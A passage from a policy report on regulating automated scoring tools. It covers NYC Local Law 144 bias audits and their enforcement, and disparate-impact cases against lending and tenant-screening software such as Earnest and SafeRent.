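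| Above 40 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.6, for group A |
| Above 50 (the median) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Above 65 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.2, for group B |

The city's first draft of the rule compared average scores, which would also have missed the problem. The averages here are 56.5 and 52.2, a ratio of 0.92.

Filippi and colleagues also looked at real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cutoff. For each model, they compared the ratios at the median with those at the company's cutoff, once by race and once by sex, for 20 comparisons in all. In three of these, a group was below 0.8 at the company's cutoff but above it at the median. In one of the three, the ratio for candidates of two or more races was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff. In a fourth comparison the reverse happened,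 and the median made the tool look worse than it was in use.

The two cutoffs agreed in the other 16 comparisons, and one of the three disagreements was marginal (0.80 against 0.79). But this was a lenient test of the median, because the company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale and the researchers had expected little difference. The difference could be much larger at an employer that interviews only the top few candidates.

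The researchers proposed two other measures: the average impact ratio over every possible cutoff, and the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. These too can disagree. For candidates of two or more races, the average was 0.83, which looks acceptable, but the ratio reached 0.8 at only 65 percent of cutoffs. The researchers recommended using several measures, and said that if the employer has a fixed cutoff, it is better to test the tool at that cutoff.

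All the authors worked for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits, so they may benefit from more elaborate requirements. But anyone can check the argument about the median with 20 numbers.

### Getting the data and staying independent

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked poorly.

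Many auditors had trouble getting data, because the vendor often holds the records but has no duties under the law. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles and said they had to be aggressive to obtain the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements had kept data from them. Some clients handed over little until the first results suggested a problem.

Auditors also depend on the client's honesty about the data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Despite the city's ban on estimates, auditors often inferred applicants' race or sex from their names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men, because about half the US population is male.

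Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor should at least be able to submit inputs of their choice to the tool and see the outputs. An auditor could then submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, as researchers have done with language models. If the scores differed, the auditor would know that the name caused the difference.

An impact ratio can't isolate the cause like this, because groups of real applicants may differ in experience or qualifications. But it can detect harm that a test that varies names would miss, such as when a tool penalizes gaps in employment and so rejects more mothers. Local Law 144 requires only the ratio. Cen and Alur also acknowledge that submitting inputs can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice.

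The city's legal definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who has helped build, distribute or use the tool. It also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a material financial interest in either. Groves and colleagues nonetheless heard that some employers had carried out early audits themselves, on the theory that another department was independent, even though the definition excludes the employer's own staff.

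But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor. The city doesn't license auditors, keep a list of approved ones or set minimum qualifications. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client to a competitor. Three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so their practices have a large influence on what a bias audit involves.

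The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed most about whether an auditor may also give advice. Some prepared clients for audits, some conducted the audits, some suggested fixes, and some certified other people's audits. Several did more than one of these. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One auditor replied, in effect, that helping a client organize its data had made the audit better.

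Both sides have a point, but the risk depends on the kind of advice. An auditor who tells a client to keep complete records loses nothing if the next audit goes badly. An auditor who redesigns the tool's scoring has an interest in next year's audit showing that the redesign worked, and has arguably been involved in developing the tool, which the city's rule prohibits auditors from doing. The city could settle most of the argument by requiring a different firm to audit the redesigned tool.

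Auditors also lack standards for their work. One organization told Groves and colleagues that it followed an international standard written for other kinds of assurance, as well as draft criteria from another participant in the study. The researchers recommend that governments set standards for auditors and consider an oversight board like the one for financial auditing.

### A fixed formula or the auditor's judgment

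A fixed formula lets anyone compare two employers' results, keeps the audit cheap, and stops an auditor from switching to a more flattering measure after seeing the data. Several of the auditors Groves and colleagues spoke to wanted a mandatory standard metric, although one said the metric had to suit the tool's purpose.

The formula can also give absurd results when being selected is bad for the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of software from HackerRank that detects plagiarism in applicants' tests. The group this tool selects most often is treated worst, but the city's formula uses that group as the benchmark for success. The researchers had to leave these audits out of their analysis of ratios.

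*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) would give the auditor more to judge. Lam and colleagues worked for BABL AI and based the framework partly on their experience of auditing under Local Law 144. The employer or vendor would do the testing and justify its choices, such as whether a good outcome means an interview or a job offer. The auditor would then check the evidence against published criteria, which also cover whether the company has assessed the risk of bias and made a named person or team responsible for it.

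The framework can catch problems the formula would miss. In one of the paper's examples, recruiters see candidates in pages of results and are much more likely to contact people on the first page. The median score doesn't measure an applicant's chance of appearing on that page. An auditor who knew how recruiters used the tool would measure how many people from each group reached the first page.

The quality of these judgments depends on the auditor, however, and the company under audit pays the auditor. BABL AI's reports state whether a tool passed, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed one. Some tools passed in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. BABL AI may not have been lenient, since a company whose tool fails has good reason not to publish the audit, but a reader can't tell whether a pass was generous. Lam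 and colleagues recognize the conflict of interest and list government selection of auditors among the possible safeguards.

Local Law 144 fixes the formula but leaves most choices about the data open, so it gets few of the benefits of either fixed rules or discretion. Two employers can publish ratios that look comparable even though one comes from the employer's own applicants last year and the other from random numbers. Standardizing the data first would make more sense. Each employer would report the ratio for its own applicants from the past year at the cutoff it actually used, with a range to account for missing data on race and sex. It would also report the ratio with the median score as the cutoff, so that outsiders could compare employers. The auditor could explain why a ratio was misleading but couldn't leave it out.

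This would cost more, particularly for an employer that sets a different cutoff for each job. Such an employer could report its largest job categories individually and use an average over all cutoffs for the rest.

A pass mark would be harder to justify. If the city required a ratio of at least 0.8 for every group, the tools in both of its own worked examples would fail, one because of the ratio for a group of 17 women. The city could instead require employers to explain any gap that was large and unlikely to be due to chance, and to look for a less harmful alternative. An employer with a good reason for the gap could keep its tool, but employers could no longer publish such a gap and carry on without explaining it.

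None of these changes would stop a company from giving its auditor false data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited tools at random, run them jointly with the developer and the auditor, and check whether the results match the data in the audit. Even if a regulator checked only 5 percent of tools a year, a vendor with 20 audited tools would have about a 64 percent chance that at least one would be checked that year. New York City's consumer department would need more expertise to do this. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the State Comptroller found the department's existing reviews of bias audits inadequate.

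## Finding violations

New York City's consumer department mostly waited for complaints in its first two years of enforcing Local Law 144. The applicant in Queens might want to complain that the employer scored her résumé with software and never told her.

### From the applicant to an investigator

A job applicant can't complain about screening software until she knows the employer used it. An employer that obeys the notice requirement tells her, but one that ignores it sends an ordinary rejection. The applicants with the best grounds for a complaint are therefore the least likely to know they have them. An applicant could look for an audit on the employer's website, but its absence wouldn't prove a violation, because the employer may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software (a situation known as "null compliance").

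If she does find out, she has to choose the right agency. The consumer department handles missing notices and audits, while the city's Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination. The commission took an average of 593 days to close a case in 2024, according to *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (Khafagy, 2026). The mayor's budget plan for 2027 would cut the commission's funding.

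She might well call 311, the city's number for information and complaints. The New York State Comptroller's auditors made test calls to 311 for a December 2025 report on the department's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that 75 percent of these calls never reached the department. A post on an IT company's website, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, said the auditors made 12 calls and 311 routed three correctly. With so few calls, the true share that is misrouted could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent, and even 43 percent would be bad for a system that depends on complaints.

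Timko and Schmidt noted that 311 often sent the callers to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The online instructions gave no specific guidance on hiring software.

A complaint can also get lost after someone writes it down. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). Complaint records also lacked information about the problem and how the department had resolved it. If three applicants complain about the same employer and the records omit the details, an investigator may never notice the pattern.

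Even with a clear complaint, an investigator still has to learn how the employer actually uses the score, because that determines whether the law covers the tool. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" and could ask the city's technology office for help, but the auditors found that staff had made little use of either.

Six months before the audit came out, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the city had given the department no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

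These losses multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of the applicants scored by unaudited tools learn about the software, 2 percent of those complain, and 25 percent of the complaints reach the department. The department then hears from one affected applicant in 4,000 (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.25), so two complaints would mean about 8,000 affected applicants. If every call were routed correctly, the department would receive eight complaints instead of two. If half of the affected applicants learned about the software, it would receive 20 complaints with the present routing and 80 with perfect routing.

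The IT company's post also put the number of complaints for the whole two years at two. Mayuga told the council that the department had not received a significant number, and the department told the Comptroller in its reply that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But a process with this many gaps would produce few complaints even if violations were common, so the low number is very weak evidence that employers comply. The auditors pointed out that the department had never examined why there were so few complaints.

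They also found that it had done little outreach, although Mayuga had described roundtables and messages to business associations, community groups and elected officials. Both accounts could be true, because a message to a business association does not reach a rejected applicant.

### Thirty-two companies with published audits

The department did review some employers' published audits. It looked at 32 companies identified in publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results.

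The department therefore caught at most one in 17 of the problems the auditors found. Even if three-quarters of the auditors' findings were wrong, it would have caught only about a quarter of the rest.

The 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated. One company could account for several of them, so the figures do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

The results are even weaker evidence about employers in general, because all 32 companies had already published an audit. The most basic violation, using a covered tool without ever having it audited, was therefore almost impossible to find in this sample.

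The comparison is better evidence about the reviewers, because both groups examined the same companies and reached very different results. Sending the department more complaints may therefore not help much unless its reviews also improve.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which performs these bias audits and advertises them at the end of its account. DCI could gain clients if employers expect stricter enforcement. It is also one of the three firms that produced more than half of the published audit reports, so the Comptroller's criticism may cover some of its work, and it might have reason to play that criticism down. DLA Piper advises employers on complying with the law, so it too could benefit from their concern. The two accounts agree on the main figures.

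### What the department accepted and refused

The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to explain how to file a complaint, train staff across its divisions, and track each complaint from intake to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, and check that employers renew them every year. It said investigators would interview people, ask for demonstrations of tools, and read system documentation.

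It would not research why so few people complain or create a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it said it might review some.

Most of the accepted changes help only after the department has learned about an employer. By refusing the others, the department leaves out employers that nobody has reported, where most violations probably are. Lack of resources is also a poor reason for not investigating 17 potential violations. Mayuga's successor told the council in March that the department had conducted 1,230 investigations in the previous year (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). Seventeen more would have increased that number by 1.4 percent, though investigating hiring software may take longer than an average case.

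The promise to check yearly renewals could help the department find violations. Researchers found no 2024 successor to 12 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and the department could ask the employers in those 12 cases whether they still use the audited tool. Any employer that still uses it without a newer audit is breaking the law.

### Whether the department may look without a complaint

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it.

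New York City's law on automated employment decision tools doesn't require a complaint before the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can act, but it gives the department no special power to inspect employers or demand their records. Investigators therefore have to rely on the department's general powers. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for documents or testimony. The law firm discusses the department's investigative powers mainly in connection with the city's consumer protection law, so an employer might challenge a subpoena about hiring software. But it also advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them.

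The Comptroller has the better argument. Reading public websites requires no special power, and the department had already done so for the 32 companies. In its reply to the audit, the department cited its resources and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations. If it had believed the law prevented it from acting without a complaint, it could simply have said so.

The department still has to decide which employers to ask, because New York City employers, unlike Colorado insurers, do not have to file anything each year.

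### New leadership and more staff

The Comptroller's findings describe the department before Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026. His commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early action on hidden fees, subscriptions, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies. In one case, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers, Continues Fee-Free February Enforcement Blitz*, an employment agency has to pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution for charging job seekers illegal fees. None of the cases Gibson Dunn lists concerns hiring software.

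The department is also supposed to grow. In a second *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, given in May, Levine (2026) described a larger budget than the one in his March testimony.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 | $74.7 million | $78.5 million |
| Authorized staff | 484 | 561 |
| Active staff | 425 | 409 |

*Source: Levine's March testimony and Levine's May testimony*

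Authorized jobs rose by 77 while the number of employees fell by 16, leaving 152 vacancies. The mayor's plan adds a total of 181 positions by fiscal year 2029. Khafagy reported that the previous year's budget had grown to more than $85.5 million after adjustments, so the May proposal was an increase only over the original budget. Mamdani had promised $135 million during his campaign. The City Council asked for another $32 million, which would have brought the total to about $110.4 million, according to City & State (2026). By November, the department had more money and staff, according to WilmerHale.

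It is unclear how much of this will go to Local Law 144. Levine said the first new positions would help implement "major new laws", and neither testimony mentions Local Law 144. But The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, and WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities.

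As of early December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144. It could have resolved some cases privately, but the Comptroller's auditors found that enforcement actions had been rare and that the department had not followed up to make sure employers fixed the problems.

### Dozens of complaints and 260,000 workers

The same department has been much more successful at finding unpaid wages. In September 2026 it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the food delivery company DoorDash. The case began when dozens of workers reported that DoorDash had paid them late or not at all, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). An advocacy group, the Workers Justice Project, helped many of them file complaints. Investigators then analyzed detailed pay data and found more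 violations of the city's minimum pay rate. The settlement covered more than 260,000 workers.

Even if 100 workers had complained at the start, they would have been fewer than one in 2,600 of those affected. A department that only settled individual complaints would have missed almost the entire violation.

The department's new Research and Analytics Division, which uses data science and economic analysis to uncover violations, helped recover the money, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The division will also lead a new monitoring program. The department is working with the Workers Justice Project and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory on software that will let delivery workers send their trip and earnings data directly to the department, giving it a source of evidence that DoorDash does not control.

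This worked because DoorDash had records of the work and the law set a minimum rate of pay. If a worker should have earned $20 for an hour and the records show $16, DoorDash owes $4, and a computer can repeat that subtraction for every worker. Violations of Local Law 144 are harder to find because whether an employer needed an audit can depend on how much weight a recruiter gave a score, which the employer may never have written down. Unlike a delivery worker, who knows what she earned, a job applicant usually doesn't know her score or even that she has one.

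The department's approach to sick leave is a closer parallel because no single record proves a violation. Epstein Becker Green's *NYC Employers Are You Ready for a Protected Time Off Law* explains that investigators compare how much leave an employer's workers take with the average for its industry. If that amount is low, investigators look for other evidence that workers had trouble taking leave, and bring a charge only if they find some.

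The department could not simply use published audits the way it could use sick leave rates. An employer with an unusually low rate of sick leave stands out because workers elsewhere do take leave, but so few employers publish audits that an employer without one looks like nearly all the others.

### Where to look next

Complaints, random samples and company data each miss different violations.

| Starting point | What it finds well | What it misses | Experience in New York City |
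| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | Specific problems that affected people can see | Tools that applicants never learn about | Very few complaints about hiring software; dozens of complaints started the DoorDash case |
| A sample of employers | How common violations are | Most individual violators, unless the sample is very large | The department reviewed 32 companies, all with published audits |
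| Company data | Violations across a whole workforce or industry | Conduct that nobody recorded | Pay data revealed most of the DoorDash violations |

*Sources: Timko and Schmidt; NYC Mayor's Office*

A random sample would let the department estimate how many employers are breaking the law, which *Null Compliance* could not determine. The department could choose 391 employers at random, the same number as in the study, and require each to say what software it uses to score applicants, how recruiters use the scores and where it has published its audit. If 20 percent were breaking the law, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. At ten hours per employer, the work would take 3,910 hours, or roughly a year for two employees. Two employees would be less than 3 percent of the 77 positions planned for fiscal year 2027.

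A sample that size would do little to deter violations. If 20,000 employers in the city used hiring software, each would have about a 2 percent chance of being selected. Even if the department imposed the maximum yearly penalty of $546,500 on every violator it found, the expected penalty for a violator would be only about $10,700 a year.

The department could find more violators by starting with the software vendors. A few large vendors may each supply many employers in the city, so each customer list would identify far more employers than a single complaint. Investigators could compare the lists with published audits and contact customers that have not published one. Vendors might contest a demand for their lists, and the law would not cover some customers because they give the software's scores little weight.

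An investigator could then use the employer's own records to decide where to look more closely. Suppose an employer had 1,000 applicants and interviewed 95 of the 100 with the highest scores, but only five of the other 900. The investigator would have good reason to question that employer's recruiters before those of an employer whose choice of interviewees had little relation to the scores. The pattern would not prove that the score outweighed everything else, because the applicants with the highest scores might also have had the best experience.

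Investigators would still need complaints if they had better data, because without complaints they might never have requested DoorDash's pay records. But Harvard Impact Labs' *Strategic Enforcement Lab*, which is working with labor agencies in New York City, New Jersey and Maine on choosing which employers to investigate, notes that the workers most exposed to wage theft are often reluctant to complain even when they know their rights. Rejected job applicants have even less evidence on which to base a complaint. A union or legal aid group could help by collecting their rejection emails. One rejection two minutes after a 3 a.m. application could have an innocent explanation, but 50 such rejections from the same employer would strongly suggest that no person had read the applications.

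## Bringing cases in lending and housing

Once a suspicious pattern is found, someone still has to prove that a company broke the law. In lending and housing, most of that law is decades older than the software.

### How a case proceeds

The usual claim is disparate impact. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) describes the three-step test for housing cases in federal regulations:

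1. The person suing identifies a practice and shows that it caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The company shows that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the company succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

All of this takes data that the company usually holds. An attorney general can demand it before deciding whether to sue. A private plaintiff usually gets it only after a judge refuses to dismiss her suit, so the first dispute is often over how much she has to know when she files. If she wins or the company settles, the remedy can include changes to the software as well as money.

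Consumer protection law offers another basis for a case because it forbids deceiving customers. A lender that gives every rejected applicant a false reason breaks this law even if it treats all groups alike.

### Earnest's student loans

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, settled with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans. Her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation, contains the allegations. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave applicants points based partly on their college's "cohort default rate", the average rate at which its former students default on their loans. Campbell alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms.

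Suppose two nurses have the same income, debts and payment history but went to different colleges. Their lender requires 70 points on a scorecard that gives points for an applicant's college based on how her former classmates repaid their loans. The first nurse gets 10 points for her college and reaches 72. The second gets 4 and reaches 66, so the lender refuses her because of repayments she can't control.

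Earnest could have argued that the variable helped it predict defaults. Suppose that removing the variable raises the default rate among 5,000 borrowers from 3.0 to 3.1 percent, and raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.72 to 0.86. The lender would have five more defaults, which would cost it $150,000 at $30,000 each. A judge would have to decide whether the slightly less accurate model still served the lender's interest. Earnest settled before any judge considered that question. The agreement gives no approval rates by race, so outsiders can't tell how large the alleged disparity was.

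Campbell made several other allegations:

- Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before looking at their ability to repay.
- Until 2018, employees could override the model without a written policy on exceptions. One might offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm.
- Earnest designed a later model at least partly to copy these earlier decisions.
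- Some refusal notices gave wrong reasons because the real ones were missing from a drop-down menu.
- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Its own policy required written certification that new lending criteria complied with its fair lending policy, but the compliance officer never received one.

Human discretion was part of the alleged problem in this case, whereas Colorado offers human review as a protection against software. Campbell also didn't have to show that the software met a definition of AI. New York City's hiring law would not cover a hiring tool built like the original refinancing model, because people chose that model's variables and weights and the law requires a computer to have helped choose them.

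The legal basis was the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Some claims relied on the theory that a lender that violates the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act also violates the state act. Other claims didn't rely on federal law, including Campbell's allegation that deploying the models without reasonable measures against discrimination, such as testing, was itself unfair or deceptive. The agreement cites no law that expressly required such testing.

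Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), Campbell refers to "Earnest's failure to comply" as a fact, but no court found that Earnest had broken the law, so another lender could still contest every part of her theory.

Earnest had to pay the state $2.5 million, which the attorney general may spend on affected borrowers or other public purposes. It also has to:

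- test its models and automatic rejection rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint
- keep an inventory of each model's algorithm, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results
- set up an oversight team to which employees can report bias without reprisal
- record the inputs, the model's prediction and the outcome for each application
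- use interpretable models and check that every refusal notice gives accurate reasons
- stop using college default rates, school rankings and the green card rule

The first compliance report is due within 330 days after the agreement takes effect, followed by three years of annual reports. The attorney general can also ask for the raw data.

Agreeing not to use college default rates changed little at Earnest, which had stopped using them almost eight years earlier. The testing and inventory requirements will probably matter more. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for discrimination, which Colorado's 2026 act does not require of any lender. But the settlement binds only Earnest, and it doesn't specify how large a disparity would require Earnest to change a model.

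### SafeRent's treatment of housing vouchers

SafeRent sells landlords a score from 200 to 800 meant to predict how good a tenant an applicant will be. In May 2022 Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women in Massachusetts with housing vouchers, sued the company. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers, through which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord.

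Louis's voucher covered about 69 percent of her rent. For a $2,000 apartment, the agency would pay $1,380 and she would owe $620. Her old debts might help predict whether she would pay her $620, but the score did not account for the $1,380 the agency would pay. According to Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented the women, vouchers cover more than 73 percent of the rent on average.

Louis offered references from landlords and employers. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result. She ended up in a more expensive apartment in an area with more crime.

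SafeRent argued that it couldn't be liable because landlords made the decisions, as Fortune (2024) reported. Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) rejected that argument. The federal Fair Housing Act forbids making housing unavailable because of race and doesn't limit liability to whoever makes the final decision. The plaintiffs alleged that landlords chose a minimum score but couldn't change the formula or see how it weighted each factor.

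SafeRent and the management company also objected that the women had no figures on who had been refused. The women had only national credit data, in which 45.1 percent of Black consumers and 18.3 percent of white consumers had subprime scores. If a landlord rejected everyone with a subprime score, 54.9 percent of Black consumers and 81.7 percent of white consumers would pass, for an impact ratio of 0.67. But the women were suing on behalf of voucher holders, who all have low incomes, so the racial gap among them could be much smaller.

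Kelley accepted the national data as enough at this early stage, though the women would have needed better evidence at trial. They couldn't state the weight of each factor because SafeRent kept the weights secret, and she declined to penalize them for an "informational disadvantage". She had to assume that their allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the score discriminated.

Massachusetts law, unlike the Fair Housing Act, bans discrimination against people who pay with vouchers, and the claim under that law survived along with the race claims. Kelley dismissed the claim under the state's Consumer Protection Act, holding that a practice generally has to be egregious to count as unfair and that nothing in the complaint suggested SafeRent's was. Campbell later used the same act against Earnest. She had internal chats and policies that private plaintiffs lack at the start of a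 case, but the dismissal suggests that some of her claims might have failed in court.

SafeRent settled while denying wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) approved the settlement in November 2024. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) capped the company's total cost at $2.275 million. Up to $1.1 million of that could go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the rest was for tenants and administrative costs.

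The settlement also changed the product for five years. Landlords who use SafeRent's scoring model for affordable housing no longer receive a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. Landlords who use its other models must certify that the applicant has no voucher before they can see a score. SafeRent can score voucher holders again if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization both sides accept, finds a new score valid for them.

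This fixes the defect the women complained about, and the agreement doesn't limit the changes to Massachusetts. But landlords can still receive an applicant's credit history and an ordinary credit score from another company, neither of which reflects the voucher. A landlord who wants a simple cutoff can use that credit score.

### When the landlord chooses the settings

The same company, under its earlier name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won a similar case in February 2026. In 2016 a landlord in Connecticut refused to let Mikhail Arroyo, who had a serious brain injury, move in with his mother after CoreLogic's software found a pending shoplifting charge. Pennsylvania later withdrew the charge. His mother argued that screening tenants by criminal record had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

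The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with Kelley that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a screening company. But it ruled that CoreLogic had not caused this refusal. The landlord chose which offenses counted and how far back to look, could see the full record, and made the decision. Under the court's test, the harm has to follow directly from the company's conduct, and being foreseeable to the company isn't enough.

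Differences between the two products could justify different results, since SafeRent's customers allegedly chose only a cutoff for a score they couldn't examine, while CoreLogic's customers configured the search themselves. But the ruling gives vendors a reason to offer landlords more settings, even if many landlords never change the defaults. Arroyo's landlord told a state agency that it did not know the facts behind the criminal background findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. A lawsuit over Workday's hiring software raises a similar question about who is responsible.

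The court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, could not sue over the money it had spent responding to the software. That matters because such groups often see a pattern across many applicants that no single applicant could see.

The state's civil rights process helped Arroyo much sooner. His mother filed a complaint with Connecticut's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which held a hearing in June 2017, and the landlord let him move in ten days later.

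### Rent-setting software

Software can also harm renters without treating any group worse than another. If it raises every tenant's rent by $100, a test for disparate impact won't detect the harm. In 2024 the Justice Department and several states brought an antitrust suit against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords shared private data on rents and occupancy through the software, and that this helped them raise rents together instead of competing for tenants.

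In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, though it could still train its models on such data at least 12 months old. A New York law goes further by banning landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates information from several owners. RealPage sued to block the law on free speech grounds. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry, but only when companies use them as part of an anticompetitive agreement or coerce others into following the algorithms' prices. New York's ban is easier to enforce because an investigator can examine what the software does without having to prove a conspiracy.

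### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In January 2023 the Justice Department supported Louis and Douglas with a filing on how the Fair Housing Act applies to screening software. Two years later the federal government reversed its position on disparate impact. The National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations* explains that in April 2025 President Trump directed agencies, through Executive Order 14281, to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

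In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule amending Regulation B on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. In it, the bureau takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

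The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in May, argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs also include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for bias. Both expect to lose business because of the rule, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Lost sales may establish injury in court more easily than an advocacy group's spending, which was not enough in the Connecticut case.

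In January, the federal housing department proposed removing its disparate impact regulations, including the three-step test (HUD, 2026). This would have less effect than the lending rule because the Supreme Court decided in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims, and an agency can't overrule that by deleting a regulation. The court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also allows them. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether judges will accept the bureau's interpretation.

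The change could weaken a future case like Earnest's. Campbell first argued that using college default rates violated the federal credit act and therefore state law too. If the federal act covers only intentional discrimination, that argument fails, and she would have to show that the practice was unfair under state law alone. The claim about inaccurate refusal notices doesn't depend on disparate impact.

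States can keep disparate impact claims in their own law. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules in December 2025 that explain how these claims work under the state's Law Against Discrimination, in fields including housing, lending and employment. The highest court in Massachusetts recognized such claims under the state's housing discrimination law in 2016, and Illinois's House Bill 3773 applies the theory to AI in employment. These laws don't depend on the federal regulations, although state courts often borrow the federal test and would have to decide whether to keep using it.

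### Whether older law is enough

PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) argued that existing laws may pose the more immediate legal risk for businesses using AI. Campbell had taken a similar position in an April 2024 advisory. The Earnest case is good evidence for this view, since Campbell obtained money, testing and a change of practice without a new statute.

Older laws can also apply to new kinds of products. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes Pennsylvania's action against the chatbot company Character.AI as a leading example of states acting against AI products that present themselves as substitutes for licensed professionals. Users can see how a chatbot presents itself, though, while a rejected borrower can't see that her college counted six points against her.

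The opposing view is that older law works only after harm has become visible. The housing test can apply earlier, because it covers a practice that "predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect. But outsiders seldom learn about a practice until it has hurt someone, and the cases then take years.

| Case | Starting point | Result | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earnest, college default rates | Practice ended, September 2017 | Settlement, July 2025 | Almost 8 years |
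| Earnest, green card rule | Practice ended, June 2023 | Settlement, July 2025 | 2 years |
| SafeRent | Lawsuit filed, May 2022 | Settlement approved, November 2024 | 2.5 years |
| CoreLogic | Applicant refused, April 2016 | Ruling for the company, February 2026 | Almost 10 years |

*Sources: Massachusetts Attorney General's Office; *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release*; U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit*

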